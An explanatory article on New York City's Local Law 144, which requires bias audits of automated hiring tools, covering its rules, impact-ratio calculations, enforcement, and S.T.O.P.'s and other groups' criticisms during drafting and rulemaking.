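# S.T.O.P.'s criticism of New York City's Local Law 144 on automated hiring audits

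## What does Local Law 144 require of employers?

Local Law 144 of 2021 is a New York City law on software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates in advance. The City Council passed the law on 10 November 2021 by 38 votes to 4. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) issued the final rules in April 2023 and began enforcement on 5 July 2023.

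The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York non-profit, is one of the law's critics. It goes to court, promotes legislation and runs public education against what it calls "discriminatory surveillance". Albert Fox Cahn started the group in 2019, according to the digital rights organisation EFF, and led it as executive director throughout the dispute over the law. Michelle Dahl now holds that post. She announced the change in *Introducing our new Executive Director!* (Dahl, 2025) and said that Cahn would stay on as a board member and founder-in-residence.

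### Which tools and which candidates

The law covers software it defines as an "automated employment decision tool", or AEDT. Under the New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), a tool qualifies if it derives from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence, if it issues a "simplified output" such as a score, classification or recommendation, and if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. For example, a program that ranks applicants by how well their cover letters match the job description issues a simplified output. The statute excludes spam filters, calculators, spreadsheets and databases, and the rules exclude software that only transcribes an interview or converts a résumé to another format.

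DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) adds two conditions for the law to apply. First, the computer must at least partly determine which inputs matter and how much, so the law doesn't cover a points system whose weights a recruiter sets by hand. Second, the employer must rely on the output alone, weight it more than any other single criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions. Critics dispute this definition.

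The law applies at any stage of selection after a person has applied, including a first screening of résumés that a human recruiter later reviews. DCWP's guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), defines a candidate as a person who has applied for a specific position, so employers can still use unaudited software to search a résumé bank or choose whom to invite to apply.

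The law covers jobs at an office in the city, even part-time, and fully remote jobs that belong to a city office. It also covers any employment agency located in the city. The duty to notify applicants, however, extends only to city residents. If a New Jersey commuter applies for a job in Manhattan, any automated tool used to assess them should have been audited, but the employer need not tell them about it.

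### The yearly audit

The employer or employment agency, not the tool's vendor, is responsible for the audit, though a vendor may arrange one and offer it to its customers. The auditor must be independent, which rules out anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and anyone who works for, or has a financial interest in, the vendor or an employer that wants to use the tool. DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors. During the public consultation, one commenter on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* objected that auditors also sell a service and might favour large clients, and that nobody regulates their market.

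The auditor normally uses historical data, which are records of how the tool has treated real candidates. Several employers may pool their records, even if they hired for different kinds of jobs. An employer that already uses the tool may rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own data, but a first-time user may rely entirely on other companies' data. An employer's published figures can therefore describe mostly people who applied to other companies for different kinds of jobs.

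If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, but the summary must explain why and say where the data came from. DCWP has not set a threshold for statistical significance or a standard for test data. It forbids auditors to infer a person's race or sex, for instance with software. The calculations exclude candidates who did not state either one, and the summary reports only how many there were.

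### How the arithmetic works

The audit tests for disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral produces a markedly worse outcome for one protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. For a tool that advances or rejects candidates, the auditor needs two figures for each group.

Selection rate = candidates in the group who advance ÷ all candidates in the group

Impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

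Here is an invented example. A tool screens 700 applicants and advances 200 of the 400 men and 90 of the 300 women.

| Group | Applied | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 200 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The women's ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 0.60. Put another way, women advanced at 60% of the rate of men.

The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and then for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity. The combinations can reveal gaps that don't appear in the simpler comparisons. In a sample audit that DCWP published with the rules, women have an impact ratio of 0.979 and the lowest ratio for any racial or ethnic group is 0.84. When the same applicants are grouped by both sex and race or ethnicity, the ratio for Native American or Alaska Native women is 0.789.

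That last figure is based on 17 applicants, of whom 7 advanced. The rules let an auditor leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, and 17 people are less than 1% of this sample. The summary must still give the auditor's reason for leaving it out, the number of applicants and their selection rate, so readers can calculate the missing ratio themselves.

Some tools give each candidate a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate based on that median.

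Scoring rate = candidates in the group who score above the sample's median ÷ all candidates in the group

Impact ratio = the group's scoring rate ÷ the scoring rate of the highest-scoring group

DCWP's example is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". 54.3% of the men and 44.7% of the women score above the median, so the women's ratio is 0.82.

The scoring rate doesn't measure how far above or below the median a candidate scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test, 50 of each score above the median, and men get the ten highest scores. The impact ratio would be 1.00, but an employer that interviewed only the top ten would interview no women. Holistic AI, an AI governance company, raised a related problem with DCWP in January 2023, warning that the metric can be misleading when scores form two clusters.

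### No pass mark

The usual standard for judging an impact ratio is the four-fifths rule, which comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines are for federal agencies such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against workplace discrimination. Under the guidelines, as codified by the EEOC (2024), a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact", their term for disparate impact.

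It is a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can still count against an employer if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if the numbers are small or a special recruiting drive produced an unusual pool of applicants.

The hypothetical hiring tool fails this test. Its ratio is 0.60, well below 0.80, and with 400 men and 300 women, chance is a poor explanation for a gap of 20 percentage points. The tool would have had to advance 120 women instead of 90 to reach four-fifths. Under the federal guidelines, an employer using such a tool would generally have to validate it by producing evidence that it measures or predicts job performance. A validity study should also look for equally useful alternatives with less adverse impact.

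Local Law 144 requires none of this. The employer must publish the 0.60 ratio but may keep using the tool. DCWP designed its calculations to be consistent with the federal guidelines but did not adopt the four-fifths threshold or any other. Its "culture fit" sample includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, which triggers no further duty. In its guidance, the department states that the law "does not require any specific actions" in response to an audit's results, though it reminds employers that other discrimination laws may.

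The EEOC submitted for White House review a plan to withdraw the federal guidelines, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported. The agency's agenda projected final action on the guidelines' interpretive portions in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. New York's impact ratio does not depend on the outcome because the formula is in the city's own rules.

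### Publication and notice

Before using a tool, the employer must post the audit's date and a summary of its results in the employment section of its website. The summary has to include:

- the source of the data and an explanation of them;
- the number of people whose sex or race was unknown;
- the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate and the impact ratio for each category, subject to the 2% exception.

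The employer must also give the date it began using the tool. It can use a clearly labelled link to material on another site, but the material must stay up for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool. The employer can keep the full audit private.

Employers must also notify candidates and employees who live in the city at least ten business days before using an AEDT on them. The notice must state that the employer will use an AEDT and list the qualifications or characteristics it will assess. Employers must disclose the type of data, its source and how long they keep it, either on their website or within 30 days of a candidate's written request, unless disclosure would break another law or interfere with a law enforcement investigation.

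NYU Langone Health, which had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posted positions in one year, told DCWP that the ten-day waiting period would prolong staff shortages. The final rules let employers easily avoid most of that delay for job applicants by posting a general notice on their employment page, which need not name a particular position. Once the notice has been up for ten business days, the employer can screen applicants for a new job on the day it posts the job.

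The statute requires the notice to "allow a candidate to request an alternative selection process or accommodation". DCWP's rules require the notice to explain how to make such a request, but they do not require the employer to provide an alternative process. A candidate with a disability may still have a right to a reasonable accommodation under other laws.

### Penalties and enforcement

An employer faces a civil penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and for each additional violation on the same day, then $500 to $1,500 for each later violation. Each day an employer uses a tool unlawfully counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 consecutive days, and committed no other violation, would owe at most $44,000: $500 for the first day and $1,500 for each of the other 29. Failures to notify count separately, so an employer with many applicants could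 owe much more. The law penalizes employers for missing audits, summaries or notices, but not for a poor impact ratio.

DCWP enforces the law. Cases for penalties go to an administrative tribunal, and the corporation counsel, the city's chief lawyer, can ask a court to order compliance. Candidates can complain to the department, whose *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page invites reports of missing audits, summaries and notices. DCWP asks complainants to include the name and type of the tool, which is hard for someone who never received a notice. The statute does not expressly give harmed people a right to sue under it (a private right of action), but it preserves any rights they have to sue under other laws.

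### What the audit leaves out, and which other laws apply

The required figures cover sex and race or ethnicity, alone and in combination. They leave out age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. A tool that rejected every applicant over 60 could still have an impact ratio of 1.00 in every published row. The statute sets a minimum, so an auditor may test for other traits, but an employer does not have to commission those tests.

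The gap arises because the law borrows its categories from the EEO-1, a yearly federal form. Larger companies use the form to report how many men and women they employ and how many workers of each race and ethnicity (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish it. The local statute defines its categories as those that employers are "required to" report under the federal rule, and neither the statute nor DCWP's rules provide for the repeal of that requirement.

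Other discrimination laws apply whatever the audit shows. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, wrote that the disparate-impact provisions of the federal Civil Rights Act of 1964 cover AI hiring tools just as they cover any other screening device. She also warned that the Trump administration was attacking this protection. Separate federal statutes prohibit discrimination based on age and disability, as does the city's Human Rights Law. DCWP refers discrimination claims to the New York City Commission on Human Rights, which enforces the city law. A published ratio of 0.60 for women does not violate Local Law 144, but a woman rejected by the tool could cite it as evidence in a claim under these other laws.

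## What did S.T.O.P. object to, and what did it want instead?

S.T.O.P. began criticising Local Law 144 in 2020, when it was still a City Council bill called Introduction 1894. The early version mainly regulated companies that sold hiring software. According to a summary by CDIA (2021), a trade association for the consumer data industry, a company could sell a tool only if the tool had undergone a bias audit in the past year and came with free yearly audits. Employers would have had to tell candidates within 30 days that they had used a tool and which qualifications it screened for.

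On 11 November 2020 twelve organisations, including S.T.O.P., the AI Now Institute and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, wrote to the bill's sponsor, Majority Leader Laurie Cumbo. Two days later S.T.O.P.'s director, Albert Fox Cahn, attached the letter to his testimony before the Council's Committee on Technology. In *Statement of Albert Fox Cahn, Esq*, Cahn (2020) agreed that the city urgently needed a law against algorithmic discrimination but feared that this bill would backfire.

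He argued for regulation because one biased system can affect thousands or even millions of candidates, far more than any single employer could, and those it harms may never find out why they were rejected. He gave the example of a recruiting tool that Amazon began building in 2014, which learned from past hiring and marked down women who had attended all-women's colleges. He also cited a healthcare algorithm that missed more than half of the Black patients who needed complex care. Both examples show that software can discriminate, but neither compares it with human recruiters judging the same applicants. That comparison became more important when S.T.O.P. later asked employers to go back to hiring by hand.

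### Too few tools and too few decisions

Cahn called the bill's definition of a covered tool "artificially narrow". He argued that the harm doesn't depend on how advanced the software is, and that simpler products were more common. The twelve groups gave the examples of applicant tracking systems, which store and sort applications, and online personality tests. They suggested covering "any software, system, or process" that aims to automate, aid or replace human decisions about employment.

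They also wanted the bill to cover more kinds of decisions. Cahn listed promotions, schedules and raises, and asked that the city government's roughly 325,000 workers have the same protection as employees of private companies.

The groups offered their definition as one possibility, and it would have needed some limits. Read literally, it includes a spreadsheet that a recruiter uses to sort applicants, whereas the enacted law excludes spreadsheets.

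### Audits without an agreed standard

The bill required a bias audit but didn't explain how to do one. Cahn said there was no meaningful guidance for many kinds of tool. The twelve groups feared that a vendor could comply by running a superficial check on its own product, so they asked for independent auditors, tests of accessibility for disabled applicants and a search for less discriminatory alternatives.

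A year later, in Gotham Gazette's *Mayor Must Veto Bill Passed by City Council*, Cahn and Evan Enzer, a legal fellow at S.T.O.P., wrote that requiring an algorithmic audit in 2021 was like requiring financial audits before anyone had developed modern accounting rules. Accounting rules settle questions such as when a company may count a sale as income, so two auditors who examine the same books should reach similar conclusions. If each auditor can choose the rules, an outsider can learn very little from a clean report.

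The choice can change an audit's result. In an invented example, a tool advances 2,500 of 5,000 men and 2,250 of 5,000 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold, so an auditor who uses that rule reports no problem. But an auditor who tests for statistical significance reports a disparity, because chance would almost never produce a gap of five percentage points between groups this large.

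The twelve groups pointed out that federal agencies use both kinds of test, and that courts have refused to adopt a single arithmetic measure because the right one depends on the context. The lack of a single measure supports their complaint that the bill was vague, but it also makes their request for a clear standard harder to meet, since a measure that suits one job may be wrong for another. DCWP's rules later prescribed a formula but did not set a passing score.

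S.T.O.P. also objected to the timing of the audit. Under the city's Human Rights Law, disparate impact is judged against the pool of people who applied, or could have applied, for a particular job. A vendor can't measure that impact before selling the tool, because only the employer has the applicants' data. An audit tied to sales also misses software that companies build for themselves, so it would not have covered Amazon's recruiting tool, the best-known case of biased hiring software.

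By April 2021, S.T.O.P. doubted that auditors could assess hiring systems at all. In Fast Company's *We don't need weak laws governing AI in hiring*, Cahn and Justin Sherman, the group's technology adviser, wrote that machine-learning systems were often too complex to audit meaningfully. They singled out Pymetrics, a New York company that assessed applicants through online games and said it removed bias from its models. They argued that the model is only one part of a hiring system and that checking it alone is like declaring a car safe because the engine runs well. They expected auditing to become useful in time and did not object to companies trying it voluntarily, but thought it was too immature to write into law.

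### No consequence for a biased tool

A better audit would not have satisfied Cahn, because the bill did not outlaw biased tools. A vendor could keep selling a product even after an audit found it biased. He asked the Council to ban any tool with reported evidence of bias in the previous year and to penalize vendors that sold such tools and employers that used them.

He also wanted vendors and employers to share "joint and several" liability, which lets a victim recover the full damages from either one. For example, if a small software company went bankrupt, a rejected applicant could still collect the full amount from the employer.

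Cahn and Enzer told Gotham Gazette readers that a failed audit would have "no consequences", but that is true only of the audit law itself. In 2020 the twelve groups had acknowledged that a biased tool might make its vendor and the employer liable under existing human rights law. They wanted the new law to create liability as well, and to state that complying with it was no defence against other claims.

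Publicity might have pressured employers even without a penalty, but S.T.O.P. thought the public would see too little. The 2020 proposal called for companies to report all their audit results to the city's Commission on Human Rights, which would publish as much as possible and keep a list of banned tools. The bill that passed required employers to publish only a summary. Cahn and Enzer objected that outsiders would need to examine the whole system, from its training data to the way employers applied its results. An impact ratio can show that women do worse, for instance, but not whether the cause is the training data, the test questions or the employer's cut-off score.

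### Who would enforce it

The twelve groups warned that even the best law would be "little more than a dead letter" if the people it protected could not sue. Cahn called private lawsuits a "force multiplier" for city agencies. He also asked that employers or vendors who lost in court pay the winner's legal fees. Without that rule, a low-paid applicant with a good case might be unable to afford a lawyer, or might spend more on one than the case was worth.

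S.T.O.P. also doubted that the city could enforce the law. The day after the Council passed the bill, S.T.O.P. (2021) said that unnamed city agencies had told lawmakers they were unable to enforce it. Cahn and Enzer wrote in Gotham Gazette that the law gave enforcement to the Commission on Human Rights, whose staff had told the Council that the commission lacked the capacity.

They named the wrong agency. The law published by the New York City Council authorises the corporation counsel to go to court "on behalf of the department", meaning the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). It mentions the Commission only to preserve the Commission's existing power to enforce the city's Human Rights Law. A DCWP transcript (2023) shows that the department also proposed the rules and held the public hearing on them in January 2023.

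The mistake weakens the argument about capacity, since a staff shortage at the Commission is weak evidence of one at DCWP. It doesn't affect the argument for private lawsuits, which would matter whichever agency was in charge.

### From amendments to a veto

In November 2020 S.T.O.P. wanted a stronger bill. The twelve groups said they could not support the draft, but they praised Cumbo's leadership and offered to help rewrite it. In S.T.O.P.'s *12 Civil Rights Groups Warn NYC Legislation May 'Rubberstamp' Biased A.I* (2020), Cahn invited Council members to work with the groups on legislation with "real consequences" for companies. Twenty organisations were still asking for amendments the following February. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Amendments to Int. No. 1894* (2021), they urged the Council to protect disabled applicants, noting that about 34% of people with disabilities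 had jobs, compared with 79% of people without disabilities.

In April 2021 S.T.O.P. changed its main demand. Its *Letter to Council Member Cumbo on Amending Intro 1894-2020*, which thirteen organisations signed, repeated many of the objections the groups had raised months before. They now asked the Council to drop the audit requirement and impose a complete moratorium on automated employment tools until it could develop a workable system of regulation. Cahn and Sherman made the same request in the Fast Company article. Its headline called for a "ban", but they proposed a pause, during which employers would use "manual HR techniques". They admitted that this might hold back some useful technology.

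In the 2020 letter, the signatories wanted to ban only tools that an audit had found to be biased, which would have left employers free to use others. The 2021 letter called for a temporary halt to all automated hiring tools. S.T.O.P. (2023) later blurred this difference, citing both letters when it stated that the groups in its coalition had "repeatedly called for an outright ban on A.I. in employment".

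The coalition had also changed. Of the twelve organisations that signed in 2020, only S.T.O.P., the AI Now Institute, BetaNYC and the National Employment Law Project signed the moratorium letter. The eight that did not sign it included the New York Civil Liberties Union, the Legal Aid Society and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund. They may have agreed with it, but neither letter is evidence that they did. Cahn and Sherman nevertheless cited the NAACP fund and the Civil Liberties Union as signatories of the 2020 letter in an article that argued for a moratorium.

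After the Council passed an amended bill on 10 November 2021, S.T.O.P. asked Mayor Bill de Blasio to veto it. In its press release, S.T.O.P. acknowledged that the Council had adopted some of the improvements advocates suggested, though far fewer than they wanted. But in Gotham Gazette, Cahn and Enzer wrote that the Council had made the bill "even weaker". They asked for a replacement that would require deep transparency, ban biased systems and let people sue. This was closer to the 2020 demands than to a moratorium on every tool. De Blasio neither signed nor vetoed the bill, and it became law in December.

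### Is a weak law worse than none?

S.T.O.P. argued for a veto on the grounds that the law would do more harm than having no law. In Fast Company, Cahn and Sherman warned of "a false sense of accountability". Cahn and Enzer later argued that vendors would assure employers a tool was safe to use because it complied with the city's rules, even though compliance would prove only that the tool had been audited, not that it was fair. More employers would then buy such tools, and more applicants would face biased software.

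Cahn and Sherman also feared that other places would copy New York, and that if software companies could shape the rules there, they could do so anywhere.

Other critics shared part of this view. Alexandra Givens, president of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told the Associated Press that audits could give vendors a "fig leaf" for risky products (O'Brien, 2021, *A new bill would limit employers' use of A.I. hiring tools*). Pymetrics had lobbied for the bill, which favoured companies that already published fairness audits. HireVue, a video-interview company, also welcomed it. Their support fits S.T.O.P.'s suspicion that the industry expected to profit, though companies might also welcome a good law they already complied with.

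Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, made the best case against S.T.O.P.'s position, though she agreed with the group about many of the bill's faults. In *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich before New York City Council Committee on Technology*, Stoyanovich (2020) also warned against a "rubber stamp" and asked for uniform, public audit criteria that went beyond disparate impact. She told Glover (2021), in *NYC May Regulate Hiring Algorithms. Here's What That Means*, that third parties should carry out the audits. After the bill passed, she told O'Brien that its audit requirements were "very easy to meet".

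She still supported the bill because employers were already using these tools with almost no regulation and applicants didn't know. She told Glover that employers would disclose this only if the law forced them to. She wanted employers to give applicants a short, standard summary of what the tool looked for, like the nutrition label on food, so that applicants could correct mistakes, challenge a decision or learn what to improve. The bill's supporters similarly compared the bill to the city's rule requiring chain restaurants to post calorie counts, which became a model for the rest of the country.

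Disclosure can also expose a tool that doesn't work, which a bias audit can miss. Stoyanovich (2023), in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich*, told DCWP that the notice to candidates mattered more than the audit because the notice could help show whether a tool worked. She and her colleagues had tested two products that produced personality profiles of job applicants. Crystal often gave a different profile when it received the same résumé as plain text instead of a PDF, and Humantic AI gave different results for a person's résumé and LinkedIn profile. A tool that scored people at random would probably pass a bias audit, since men and women would do about equally well. Applicants who knew what the tool claimed to measure would at least have grounds to question the result.

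Stoyanovich also rejected the argument about agency capacity. In her 2020 testimony, she said that nobody would accept a shortage of money as a reason to sell untested medicine or open an unsafe bridge, and she offered the city help from academics. She thought regulators would have to learn by doing, since there was no audit standard. In NYU Tandon's *New York City moves to regulate how AI is used in hiring*, she said the law had loopholes but was "much better than not having a law".

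Stoyanovich's reply is stronger against S.T.O.P.'s call for a veto than against its call for a moratorium. Under a moratorium, employers would have had no automated tools to disclose. But the mayor could not turn the bill into a moratorium. A veto would have left employers free to use the same tools without audits or notices, at least until the Council passed something else. To show that this was preferable, S.T.O.P. needed evidence that the law would lead employers to use more biased software or would delay a better law. Its articles gave a plausible account of how that could happen but no data. Stoyanovich's case also depended on an untested assumption, that employers would give the notices and applicants would understand them.

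### What S.T.O.P. has asked for since

S.T.O.P.'s *Testimony and Memos*, the group's online list of its submissions, includes nothing to DCWP on the 2022–2023 rules for Local Law 144. But the list is incomplete, since it omits testimony the group gave to the City Council in October 2024.

That testimony concerned three bills on the city government's own use of AI. *Testimony by Darío Maestro* welcomed all three on S.T.O.P.'s behalf but asked for amendments. One bill called for best practices without setting minimum standards for tools or specifying what audits should test. Maestro recommended a temporary moratorium on AI in sensitive areas, including employment, until the city had such standards. A second bill would have created an oversight office with only an advisory role. Maestro wanted the office to be able to investigate and penalize, and suggested that it also be able to subpoena a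 system's code and test it for bias.

In January 2026 S.T.O.P. made a similar case to the state Senate at a hearing on the New York AI Act. The bill would require companies to tell people before using AI in important decisions about them, and to commission regular independent audits, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that supports it. Corinne Worthington, S.T.O.P.'s advocacy manager, backed the bill's private right of action but objected to its reliance on a risk management framework from NIST, the federal standards institute. She said the framework was never meant for auditing and offers no way to decide whether an algorithm passes or fails, according to the summary of her testimony in *Hearing Report* (Gonzalez, 2026). Worthington asked the state to write its own audit standard, through the attorney general or a special commission that would consult experts and affected communities.

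She also asked lawmakers to make clear that an employer could not escape liability by relying on a developer's inadequate audit. The same question of liability arises whenever an employer covered by Local Law 144 uses an audit its vendor arranged.

Industry groups at the hearing agreed with S.T.O.P. that AI auditing was immature, but saw this as a reason not to require audits at all. Alex Spyropoulos of Tech:NYC, which represents technology companies, said that without standards, businesses would feel pressure to choose auditors who gave favourable results. Danny Manimbo of the audit firm Schellman replied that an international standard, ISO 42001, already existed and that accredited bodies were certifying companies under it. But Gonzalez described that certificate as evidence of how well a company governs its AI, whereas Worthington wanted a test that an individual tool could fail.

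## Was the law weakened on its way to the final rules?

The law was partly weakened. DCWP narrowed the range of tools the law covers and kept most of that narrowing in its final rules. However, the rules on who may carry out an audit became stricter, and DCWP rejected business groups' requests to publish less. The City Council had already made the biggest cut to the audit itself when it amended the bill.

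| Text | Which tools count | Who may audit | What the audit must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Int. 1894 as introduced, 2020 | Statistical systems that automatically filter candidates to establish a preferred one | Not specified, but the evaluation must be impartial | An assessment of whether the tool is likely to comply with employment discrimination law |
| Bill as passed, November 2021 | Tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretion | An independent auditor, a term the bill does not define | At least a test for disparate impact by sex and by race or ethnicity |
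| First draft rules, September 2022 | Tools whose output the employer uses alone, weights most, or uses to overrule or modify other conclusions | Anyone not involved in using or developing the tool | Impact ratios based on selection rates or average scores |
| Revised draft, December 2022 | The same, without "or modify" | Nobody who works for the vendor or employer, or has a financial interest in either | Scoring rates instead of average scores, explicit combinations of sex and race, and limits on data |
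| Final rules, April 2023 | The same three uses, with a looser technical definition | The same as in December | Also the number of applicants per category and the number with unknown sex or race; very small categories may be left out of the ratios |

### Which tools count

The Council partly addressed S.T.O.P.'s objection that the original definition was "artificially narrow". The 2020 wording required automatic filtering, so a program that scores applicants but leaves the choice to a recruiter fits the 2021 wording better.

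DCWP then limited "substantially assist or replace" to three cases: the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it the most weight, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. In the September draft, the third case also covered using the output to "modify" a conclusion. The December draft deleted "or modify", and the final rules did not restore it.

Suppose a recruiter plans to interview an applicant but moves her to a reserve list after seeing a poor software score. The score modified the recruiter's conclusion, so the September draft would have covered this use of the software. Under the final rules, the employer could argue that the score did not overrule the recruiter's conclusion.

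The second test, on weighting, leaves a larger gap. Schwarz (2023), in *Testimony of Daniel Schwarz*, objected on behalf of the New York Civil Liberties Union that an employer could avoid the law by using two automated tools and weighting them equally. If a résumé scorer and a video-interview scorer each count for half of the decision, the employer relies on neither alone, and neither outweighs the other. As long as neither score overrules another conclusion, the law covers neither tool, even though the decision rests entirely on software.

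Small changes in the weights alter the result:

| Criteria | Which tools the weighting test covers |
|---|---|
| Tool A 50%, tool B 50% | Neither |
| Tool A 51%, tool B 49% | A only |
| Tool A 20%, eight other criteria 10% each | A |

The last row is adapted from a question that Data & Society, a research institute, asked the department in a letter about the December draft. DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023) includes the letter. The test depends on a tool's rank among the criteria, not its share of the decision, so a tool that counts for 20% can be covered when one that counts for 50% is not.

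The Civil Liberties Union's example depends on the two scores staying separate. If software merged them into a single score and the employer relied on that score alone, the law could cover the system.

Few employers assign explicit weights. BABL AI, a company that audits algorithms, told DCWP that interview software typically shows recruiters a candidate's personality scores together with the candidate's profile and other information. An employer can then say the score was only one factor. Credo AI, which sells compliance software, added that very few organisations measure how much a tool contributes to a decision, and that it was unclear how anyone could check whether a human had really made the decision.

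BSA, a trade group for software companies, asked what proof an employer would need if its software let users override a score. The draft didn't specify any, and BSA took that to mean employers did not have to produce any. If BSA is right, an employer can exempt itself from the law by how it describes its own hiring process, and outsiders have little evidence to check that description against.

Some critics nevertheless overstated the problem. Andrew Hamilton, a former president of the National Black MBA Association's New York chapter, said at the January 2023 hearing that the draft covered only employers who had handed hiring to computers "with no human oversight whatsoever". But the weighting test also covers a tool that a human consults, if its output counts for more than any other factor. And a program that decides by itself which résumés a recruiter sees appears to meet the first test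 at that stage, even if people make the final choice.

### The technical definition

The drafts also covered only tools in which a computer identified, at least in part, the inputs and their relative importance. Credo AI gave the example of a program that scores a résumé by counting the keywords it shares with a job description. Such a program isn't trained on data, so it would fall outside the definition, although it could still put some groups at a disadvantage.

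ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria for AI, said vendors were already using the wording to avoid the law, and feared they would make their products less sophisticated for the same reason. Pymetrics warned that employers would return to older tests. It competed with those tests, so it had a commercial interest in the argument, but S.T.O.P. had also objected in 2020 to rules that depended on how advanced the software was.

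Under the December draft, the law would cover a tool only if its developers had also refined the model through cross-validation or by using training and testing data. Cross-validation means repeatedly fitting a model to one part of the data and checking it on another. HireVue told DCWP that cross-validation is good practice but not essential, so a vendor could avoid the law by skipping it. This slightly overstated the problem, because using separate training and testing data would also have met the condition. But vendors could still have avoided the law by testing their models less. The final rules dropped the condition, one of the few changes that brought more tools under the law.

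### What businesses and advocates wanted

Business groups asked for a much narrower law, but DCWP did not adopt their proposals. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted DCWP to delete the second and third tests, which would have limited the law to tools that an employer relied on alone. It argued that employers facing a labour shortage needed software to review more résumés, and that AI could help them avoid their own unconscious bias. The law firm Gibson Dunn, writing for an unnamed client, wanted the rules to cover a tool only if its output counted "substantially more" than any other criterion.

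HireVue raised more practical concerns. It asked whether the law would apply to a chatbot that asks applicants if they are over 18 and uses machine learning only to understand that "yep" means yes. It also warned that employers who normally hire within days or hours would pass over New Yorkers because of the ten-day notice period.

The Center for Democracy & Technology told DCWP that deleting "or modify" created a loophole that "could swallow the law". It argued that employers could call a tool's output a recommendation, and managers could approve it automatically or hesitate to contradict it. The group asked DCWP either to leave "substantially assist" with its ordinary meaning or to cover any output that was an important or significant factor in a decision. It also objected that the December draft limited "screening" to people who had already applied or were up for promotion, which left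 out software that decides who sees a job advertisement.

Many critics of the draft supported the law. On 20 January 2023 a coalition called AHEAD, whose signatories included the Black Institute and the Freelancers Union, asked Mayor Eric Adams not to let businesses weaken it. The coalition argued that some employers did not know whether their tools were biased and that those who suspected a problem had little incentive to look. It said published audits would change that, but only if the rules covered the tools employers commonly used.

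Council members made the same complaint. Jennifer Gutiérrez, who chaired the Committee on Technology, wrote to the department that she feared "gutting much of the original intent of this law". Selvena Brooks-Powers, who had voted for it, told the hearing that human judgment always plays some part in hiring. The law's text supports them, and it is stronger evidence of the law's meaning than what legislators say after a vote. In ordinary English, a tool can substantially assist a decision without being the most important factor in it.

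### Who may audit

DCWP's position on auditors moved away from what business wanted. The September draft required only that the auditor had not been involved in using or developing the tool. Mike Fetzer pointed out in a comment on DCWP's website that this did not require a separate company. A vendor or an employer could have the tool audited by its own employees from another team.

The December draft ruled this out. ADP, a payroll and human resources company that also supplies hiring tools, asked DCWP to reverse the change. Jason Albert, its chief privacy officer, told the hearing that a company's own experts often understood its systems best and that outside AI auditing was a young industry. The Chamber said outside audits would cost more without being more reliable, because auditors had no common standards. The job site Indeed said the United States had about 200 qualified bias auditors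 and predicted a backlog that would force employers to switch tools off.

These worries about capacity were reasonable, but in-house staff would have had no common standards either, and their employer would have had a direct interest in the result. ForHumanity supported the change and wanted DCWP to go further by adopting the definitions of independence used for financial auditors. DCWP kept the December version in the final rules.

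A formally independent auditor may still not be free to report what it finds. Jiahao Chen, who commented in his own name, warned DCWP that a client's contract could restrict which tests the auditor ran, require approval before publication or put the work under attorney-client privilege. A client could also publish favourable results from extra tests and suppress the others. Employers cannot lawfully leave out the required figures, which limits this problem, but the independence rule does not regulate such contracts.

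### What the audit must contain

Int. 1894 originally required audits to assess whether a tool was likely to comply with the city's Human Rights Law and other laws against employment discrimination. This standard was vague, but it covered age, disability and every other trait those laws protect. The Council replaced it with a test for disparate impact by sex and by race or ethnicity, which was easier to carry out but much narrower.

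Under the statute, an audit must include a test for disparate impact but is not limited to it, so DCWP could have required more. Schwarz wanted auditors to examine the training data, look for inputs that stand in for race or sex, consider less discriminatory alternatives and check that the tool measured something the job required. The final rules require none of these, though they make the minimum calculations much clearer than the statute did.

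One improvement concerned tools that score candidates. The September draft compared groups' average scores, so the result depended on the scoring scale. For example, if men average 90 and women 80, the ratio for women is 0.89. If the vendor subtracts 60 points from every score, the averages become 30 and 20 and the ratio falls to 0.67, although no candidate's rank has changed. The December draft replaced averages with the median-based scoring rate, which stays the same when the scale shifts.

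Comparing groups only at the median score can still miss bias among the highest scorers. Credo AI suggested reporting ratios at the 50th, 75th, 90th and 95th percentiles and noted that auditors could calculate all four from the same data, but DCWP kept only the median.

Its decision to let employers pool their data also divided commenters. ADP welcomed it because separate audits of the same product would burden small and medium-sized companies. But Resolution Economics, a consulting firm, objected that a company hiring truck drivers could rely on an audit based on applicants for nursing and air traffic control jobs.

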